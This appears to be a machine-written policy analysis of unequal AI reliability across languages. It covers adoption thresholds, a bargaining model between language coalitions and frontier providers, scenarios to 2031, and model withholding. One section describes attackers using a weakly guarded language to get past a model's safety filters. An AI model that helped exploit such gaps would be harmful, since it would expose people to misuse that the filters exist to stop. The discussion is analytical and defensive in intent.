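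Occhini and colleagues interpret the slowdown differently, as "lock-in", in which developers keep refining models for well-served languages and the others struggle to catch up. Their better evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Namibia and Angola, gained about four. Among the 116 languages with the most models, a language ranked 100th, for example, is expected to have about 46% fewer models than one ranked 50th. Below the top 116, the expected drop with each doubling of rank is about 69%.

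The researchers acknowledge that these counts measure effort, not quality. A Kuanyama speaker gains nothing from the 50,000th English model, but might gain a lot from one frontier model that handles Kuanyama well. The gap in the number of models can therefore widen while the gap in the best available service narrows, as it has on knowledge tests in Yoruba and Swahili.

### When a person adopts

A simple rule links quality to use. A person adopts an AI system if

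usefulness in their language − price − effort − expected harm from errors > value of the next best choice

The next best choice might be using AI in English, asking a neighbour or doing without an answer. Suppose a farmer gains $1 from a right answer and loses $2 by acting on a wrong one. Price and effort together cost $0.20 per question, and asking a neighbour is worth $0.20. If a is the share of answers that are right, the farmer adopts when

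a × $1 − (1 − a) × $2 − $0.20 > $0.20

which means that a must be above 80%. If a wrong answer cost only $0.10, as it might for someone who wants a birthday message, 45% would be enough. The same model can therefore be good enough for messages and too unreliable for crop advice.

A farmer who reads English might get $0.50 of value per question from the chatbot in English, and would switch to the local language only if the chatbot were more than 90% reliable in it. That switch would not raise the country's adoption rate, because the farmer already uses AI.

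Lower prices can make up for lower quality. In the first example, cutting the price by $0.10 lowers the accuracy the farmer needs from 80% to about 77%. For a clinic, where a wrong answer could cost thousands of dollars, the same cut would barely change the accuracy needed.

The effect of an improvement in accuracy on a population depends on how many people are close to their threshold, the minimum accuracy they require. Suppose these thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the effect of a five-point improvement at three starting levels.

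| Accuracy before and after | Share who adopt before | Share who adopt after | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% to 70% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 78% to 83% | 34.5% | 72.6% | 38 |
| 90% to 95% | 97.7% | 99.9% | 2 |

These shares apply only to people who have a device and a connection. If 30% of the population is online, the largest increase falls from 38 percentage points to 11 when measured across the whole population.

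This could explain why better AI performance in Korean may have increased adoption a lot in South Korea, while better performance in Swahili has had no obvious effect in Kenya, though other explanations fit too. It also means an average across countries, such as the adjusted adoption gap of about 2 points, is a poor predictor of how one improvement will affect adoption in one country.

People also decide whether to use a model based on how accurate they expect it to be, and they may be wrong. A farmer who believes a model is right 90% of the time will use it even if the true figure is 70%, and will be worse off than if they had asked a neighbour who is right more often. Where errors are hard to notice, poor reliability can harm users without slowing adoption.

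Organisations have more to consider than a single user does. *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), an opinion article by Zenobia Chan in The Straits Times, lists price, language, political availability and the cost of switching supplier. A ministry could estimate political availability and switching costs together. If it thinks there is a 5% chance each year of losing access to a foreign model, and replacing it in a hurry would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A backup that removed this risk would be worth up to $50,000 a year, even if the ministry never used it.

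### A bargaining example

Suppose a coalition of states with low-resource languages negotiates with the frontier side, meaning the states and companies that control the best models. The coalition could offer to open its markets, accept common safety rules and help with testing. In return, the frontier side could offer cheaper access, better service in the coalition's languages and money for local safety institutes.

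In a standard bargaining model, each side gets its outside option plus half of the remaining value. If an agreement is worth 100 and the outside options are 40 for the frontier side and 10 for the coalition, 50 remains. The coalition gets 10 + 25 = 35, and the frontier side gets 40 + 25 = 65.

Now suppose the coalition builds a local model that raises its outside option to 30. The remaining value is 30, so the coalition gets 30 + 15 = 45 and the frontier side gets 55. The coalition gets 10 more than before without walking away from the agreement.

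If building the model costs more than 10 on the same scale, it is not worth building for bargaining power alone. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that indebted governments have little room for expensive AI industrial policies and often measure their full cost badly. Even adapting an open-weight model means paying for data, staff and servers.

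A local model also adds less if a good substitute already exists. If a general open-weight model such as Gemma gives the coalition an outside option of 25, a local model that raises it to 30 improves the coalition's result by only 2.5. This is a realistic concern for Southeast Asia, because the version of SEA-LION that Google tested was barely better than the Gemma model it was built on.

Assuming equal bargaining power is generous to the coalition. If it got only a fifth of the remaining value, it would end up with 20 without the local model and 36 with it. Its gain from having the local model would then be 16, up from 10 under equal bargaining power, because a side with less bargaining power depends more on what it can do alone.

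Better outside options can also prevent an agreement. If the coalition's option rose to 65 while the frontier side's stayed at 40, the total would be 105, more than the agreement is worth, and both sides would do better alone. Failing to agree might be fine in a negotiation about prices, but in one about safety it could expose other countries to risks that neither side had counted.

The example treats dozens of governments as one party, which may be its least realistic feature. India has a huge market and its own AI companies, while Laos has neither. A frontier company could offer India a good separate deal and leave the rest of the coalition with less bargaining power.

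### Do weak safeguards give neglected states leverage?

Someone who wants help with an attack can write in any language, and translation software makes this easy. Suppose a model is available in 50 languages, and its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests in 49 of them but only 80% in the last. The average is 98.6%, but an attacker who finds the weak language gets past the safeguards 20% of the time. On this argument, everyone has an interest in good safeguards in every language, so states whose languages are neglected can ask for something in return for helping to improve safeguards in those languages.

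The interest is real, but the coalition's leverage depends on whether the company needs the state's help. In the bargaining example, if the frontier side would lose 10 from attacks without the coalition's cooperation, its outside option falls from 40 to 30 and the coalition gets 40 instead of 35. If the company could fix the problem alone at a cost of 2, its outside option would fall only to 38 and the coalition would get 36. The coalition therefore gains at most half of what it would cost the company to fix the problem alone.

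Companies have several options that don't require local help. They can translate each request into English and run it through an English filter, hire speakers of the language who live abroad, or train the model to treat a request the same way in every language. They could also block a language altogether, which would protect the rest of the world but leave speakers of that language without service.

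A state's help is more useful where these methods fail, such as when a translation loses slang or a reference to a local crime. A company also can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it may need local developers to keep safeguards in place when they adapt the model. Governments have some influence over those developers, but a government's threat to let unsafe models spread is not very credible, since its own citizens would probably suffer first.

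States must also be able to find the weaknesses. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, said at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess technology, audit its safety and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A government that cannot test a model in its own language doesn't know whether it has anything to bargain with. Song added that China was helping to build this capacity, so his remark also promoted China's role.

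Models' poor understanding of languages such as Amharic still gives some accidental protection. If models learn Amharic faster than developers extend their safeguards to it, using models in Amharic will become more dangerous, and Amharic speakers' help will become more valuable to developers until they find their own solution.

Some improvements may happen without bargaining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, the company he runs, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but customers could have a similar effect. If a few large buyers asked for refusal rates in Hausa before signing a contract, AI companies would have a commercial reason to measure them.

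### Does poor service turn states against safety rules?

Another argument is that unequal reliability will cause resentment. A government whose people get poor service from frontier models may see international safety rules as a way for the leading countries to protect their lead, and refuse to sign up to them.

Some of the leaders' statements could encourage this view. Amodei's plan for safer AI includes maintaining export controls, and he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He has reasons for linking safety to export controls, but a government that cannot buy the chips it wants might well conclude that safety policy and the pursuit of American advantage are the same thing. In November 2026, the United States also moved to limit several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns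 against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

The clearest government statement in this direction comes from China. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. But China is a rival supplier with excellent models in its own language, so his statement is weak evidence of how states whose languages AI serves poorly feel. Jia also called for AI to be secure and reliable, and did not reject safety rules.

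Complaints about exclusion are common outside governments. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Cornell University computer scientist Vashistha (2026) argues that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* calls for an approach to AI development led by the Global South. These are demands for more influence over the rules, not objections to having rules.

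Several governments have not acted as predicted. Sierra Leone, which the Microsoft study labelled low-resource, signed the Paris Call on frontier safety. Kenya helped test safeguards in Swahili. The prime minister of Barbados wants stricter control over foreign models, though language can't be the reason because Barbados is English-speaking.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI may eventually need safety rules like those for civil aviation, and that no country can deal with AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Singapore builds SEA-LION because it thinks foreign models serve its region badly, so a country can be dissatisfied with foreign models and still support safety rules. But Singapore is a weak test of the argument because it is rich and most people there can use AI in English.

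The United States is harder to explain with the resentment argument. Its people speak the language AI serves best and its companies have the best models, yet it has led the resistance to regulation. President Donald Trump warned in November against robust rules that would stifle the industry. Two months earlier his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had pressed the G20 group of large economies for lighter regulation, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Commercial interest seems to predict opposition to rules better than language does.

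None of these statements directly links poor AI service in a language to a refusal to sign a safety agreement. A fairer test would compare countries with similar incomes and alliances but different languages, and check whether those whose languages are badly served sign fewer agreements. There is not yet enough data for this, because there are so few agreements and most are voluntary.

Resentment could still affect what badly served states ask for. At the July dialogue, António Guterres called for billions more people to have access to AI and said that any future agreement must put safety first, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Governments that care mostly about access may accept safety rules if the same agreement gives them something they want, but they may ignore one that only imposes obligations.

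### Three scenarios to 2031

The scenarios below are extrapolations from the evidence of 2026, not published forecasts. More than one could come true, because Yoruba, Khmer and Acholi may have different futures. The table lists signs that would show by about 2028 which scenario a language or region is heading toward.

| Sign | The gap closes | The gap survives in places | Separate standards |
|---|---|---|---|
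| Cheap models' relative scores on knowledge tests | Above 97%, including in Wolof and Oromo | High, but still well below the best models' scores | Local models beat foreign ones of the same price |
| Agents in Amharic | Within 3 points of English | 10 points or more behind | Governments choose local agents for public services |
| Speech | Transcription works in noisy clinics and markets | Typed requests work much better than spoken ones | Local companies supply most speech tools |
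| Safety tests | One test, with similar results in every language | One test, with large differences by language and price | Different tests with different lists of harms |
| Government contracts | No mention of language | Buyers ask for results in their own language | Buyers require a local model or a local safety certificate |

### If the gap closes

This scenario assumes that cheap models keep improving as they did in 2026, and that agents then improve too. The last new version of Haiku cut the gap in Yoruba from 47 points to 13. If each new version cut it by the same proportion, the gap would be under 4 points after one more version and about 1 point after two. The last few points may be the hardest to close, but several more versions could be released in five years.

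The larger doubt is whether the gap will close for agents, which show no such trend, and for small languages. It could close for the 50 or 100 languages that companies test and stay open for thousands of others.

If AI became equally reliable in every language, adoption would probably rise less than enthusiasts expect, since language seems to account for only a small part of the gap between countries. Language would matter less in international talks, and governments would have more reason to ask for computing power, lower prices or help with lost jobs. Common safety rules would be easier to write, since one threshold could apply in every language. Safeguards would matter more, though, because misunderstandings would no longer hinder criminals. Local models would lose most of their advantage in quality, but a government might keep one as a backup.

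### If the gap survives in price, voice and agent tasks

In this scenario, the best models become excellent in most national languages, but many people can't afford them, can't type to them or need more than an answer to a question. Chan expects something similar in Southeast Asia, where people who can pay may get frontier AI and everyone else merely adequate AI.

Lower success rates and higher token use together multiply the cost of each completed task. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% of its web tasks in English and 68.9% in Amharic. If each attempt also took twice as many tokens in Amharic, a completed task that cost $0.10 in English would cost $0.24 in Amharic, or 2.4 times as much.

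Falling token prices would shrink the cost difference between the languages but leave that ratio unchanged. If tokens became 90% cheaper, a successful task would cost 1 cent in English and 2.4 cents in Amharic, and few people would notice the difference. Cheaper tokens could remove the price problem by 2031 without any progress in tokenisation. But they would not make a failed booking or a misheard symptom less harmful, so problems with reliability and speech would probably last longer than the price problem.

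This scenario would push safety norms towards more detailed reporting. A company could truthfully report that its best model is as safe in Yoruba as in English while most people in Nigeria used a free model that was much less safe. Governments and charities would have reason to ask for the cheapest version's results in each language, for both spoken and typed requests. The voluntary pledges of 2026 could develop in this direction, because their signatories have already promised to test and to measure progress.

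Current evidence supports this scenario more easily than the other two, since all three kinds of gap exist in 2026. But AI can change a lot in five years, and most of the evidence comes from cheap models that companies will soon replace.

### If regional models bring separate safety standards

For this to happen, good open-weight models must remain available to build on, and governments must have a reason to use local models even where foreign ones are better. Another sudden withdrawal of American models could give them that reason.

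There is room for more local models. Occhini and colleagues rate languages by their available text, internet infrastructure and social conditions, and find 597, mostly in Africa and Asia, that seem ready for language technology but have fewer than three models or tools. But there may be no one to pay for models in these languages. In their data, wealthier and better-connected communities tend to have more models, even after allowing for the amount of text.

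Complete separation looks unlikely. Chan expects most Southeast Asian governments to combine American, Chinese and local technology rather than choose one supplier. Many companies in Africa already combine technology in this way.

Countries could end up with different safety standards even if they use the same technology, because each can require its own safety test for any model, whoever built it. China already has extensive AI rules, and Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that they challenge the idea that global rules must start with the United States and its allies. Governments that build on Chinese models might find it convenient to copy some of China's rules, although African and Southeast Asian developers have so far switched between base models with little regard for politics.

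Separate standards could better protect people from local dangers that foreign developers overlook. But they could also weaken safety if governments used them to suppress criticism, as the Thai and Indonesian tests suggest they might, or if countries with different tests failed to warn one another about the same flaw. A regulator in Nairobi would also learn very little from a model's safety certification in Bangkok.

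Teo's comparison with aviation suggests a compromise. In aviation, countries share minimum standards for aircraft and report accidents to one another, but each has its own regulator to enforce the rules. For AI, governments could agree on common multilingual tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and leave insults, local customs and political speech to national tests. They would have to agree early, because a country that has already built its own system has less to gain from joining a common one.

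### When companies withhold their best models

All three scenarios assume that companies sell their best models, which became less certain in November 2026. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that the company restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model.

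A pause of weeks or months will hardly affect adoption in 2031. Withholding models would matter if it became normal, and Amodei wants laws that could make it so. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety improves to match. Democrats, who won the House of Representatives in November, have called AI regulation a priority, but Trump opposes strong rules and could veto them.

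Long delays in releasing models to the public could make language a secondary problem. Suppose an unreleased model completes 90% of a set of tasks in English, while the best public model completes 70% in English and 62% in Amharic. An Amharic speaker loses 8 points because of language and 20 because of the delayed release. An English speaker also loses those 20 points, so improving the public model's Amharic would not narrow the larger gap.

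A company might also withhold a model selectively by offering it to vetted organisations first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Chan warns that countries that are neither rivals of the United States nor important markets could face delayed releases or restricted features. Many states with low-resource languages fit that description, and their hospitals and banks might wait longest for models that help defend against cyberattacks.

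If closed companies stopped releasing stronger models, local models would look better by comparison. If this lasted three months and open-weight developers kept releasing better models at their current pace, the leading open-weight model's 93-day lag behind publicly available closed models would disappear, even if the companies' private models were still far ahead. Governments would then have a better alternative when bargaining with those companies and more reason to rely on regional models.

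Withholding releases would also reduce what the frontier side can offer. In the bargaining example, if this cut the value of an agreement from 100 to 80 and outside options stayed at 40 and 10, the coalition would get 25 instead of 35. With a local model, it would get 35 from the reduced agreement. If the value fell below 70, a coalition with a local model would have no reason to sign.

Language could even affect when a model is released. If Anthropic's filters work well in English but badly in Hausa, the company can delay the model for everyone, release it with Hausa blocked, or release it and accept the risk. Each week of delay hurts a company whose American rivals are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, so it would badly need Hausa speakers who could test and improve the filter. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators such as METR employee-like access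 to its models, and a team of Hausa or Amharic speakers could work the same way before a release.
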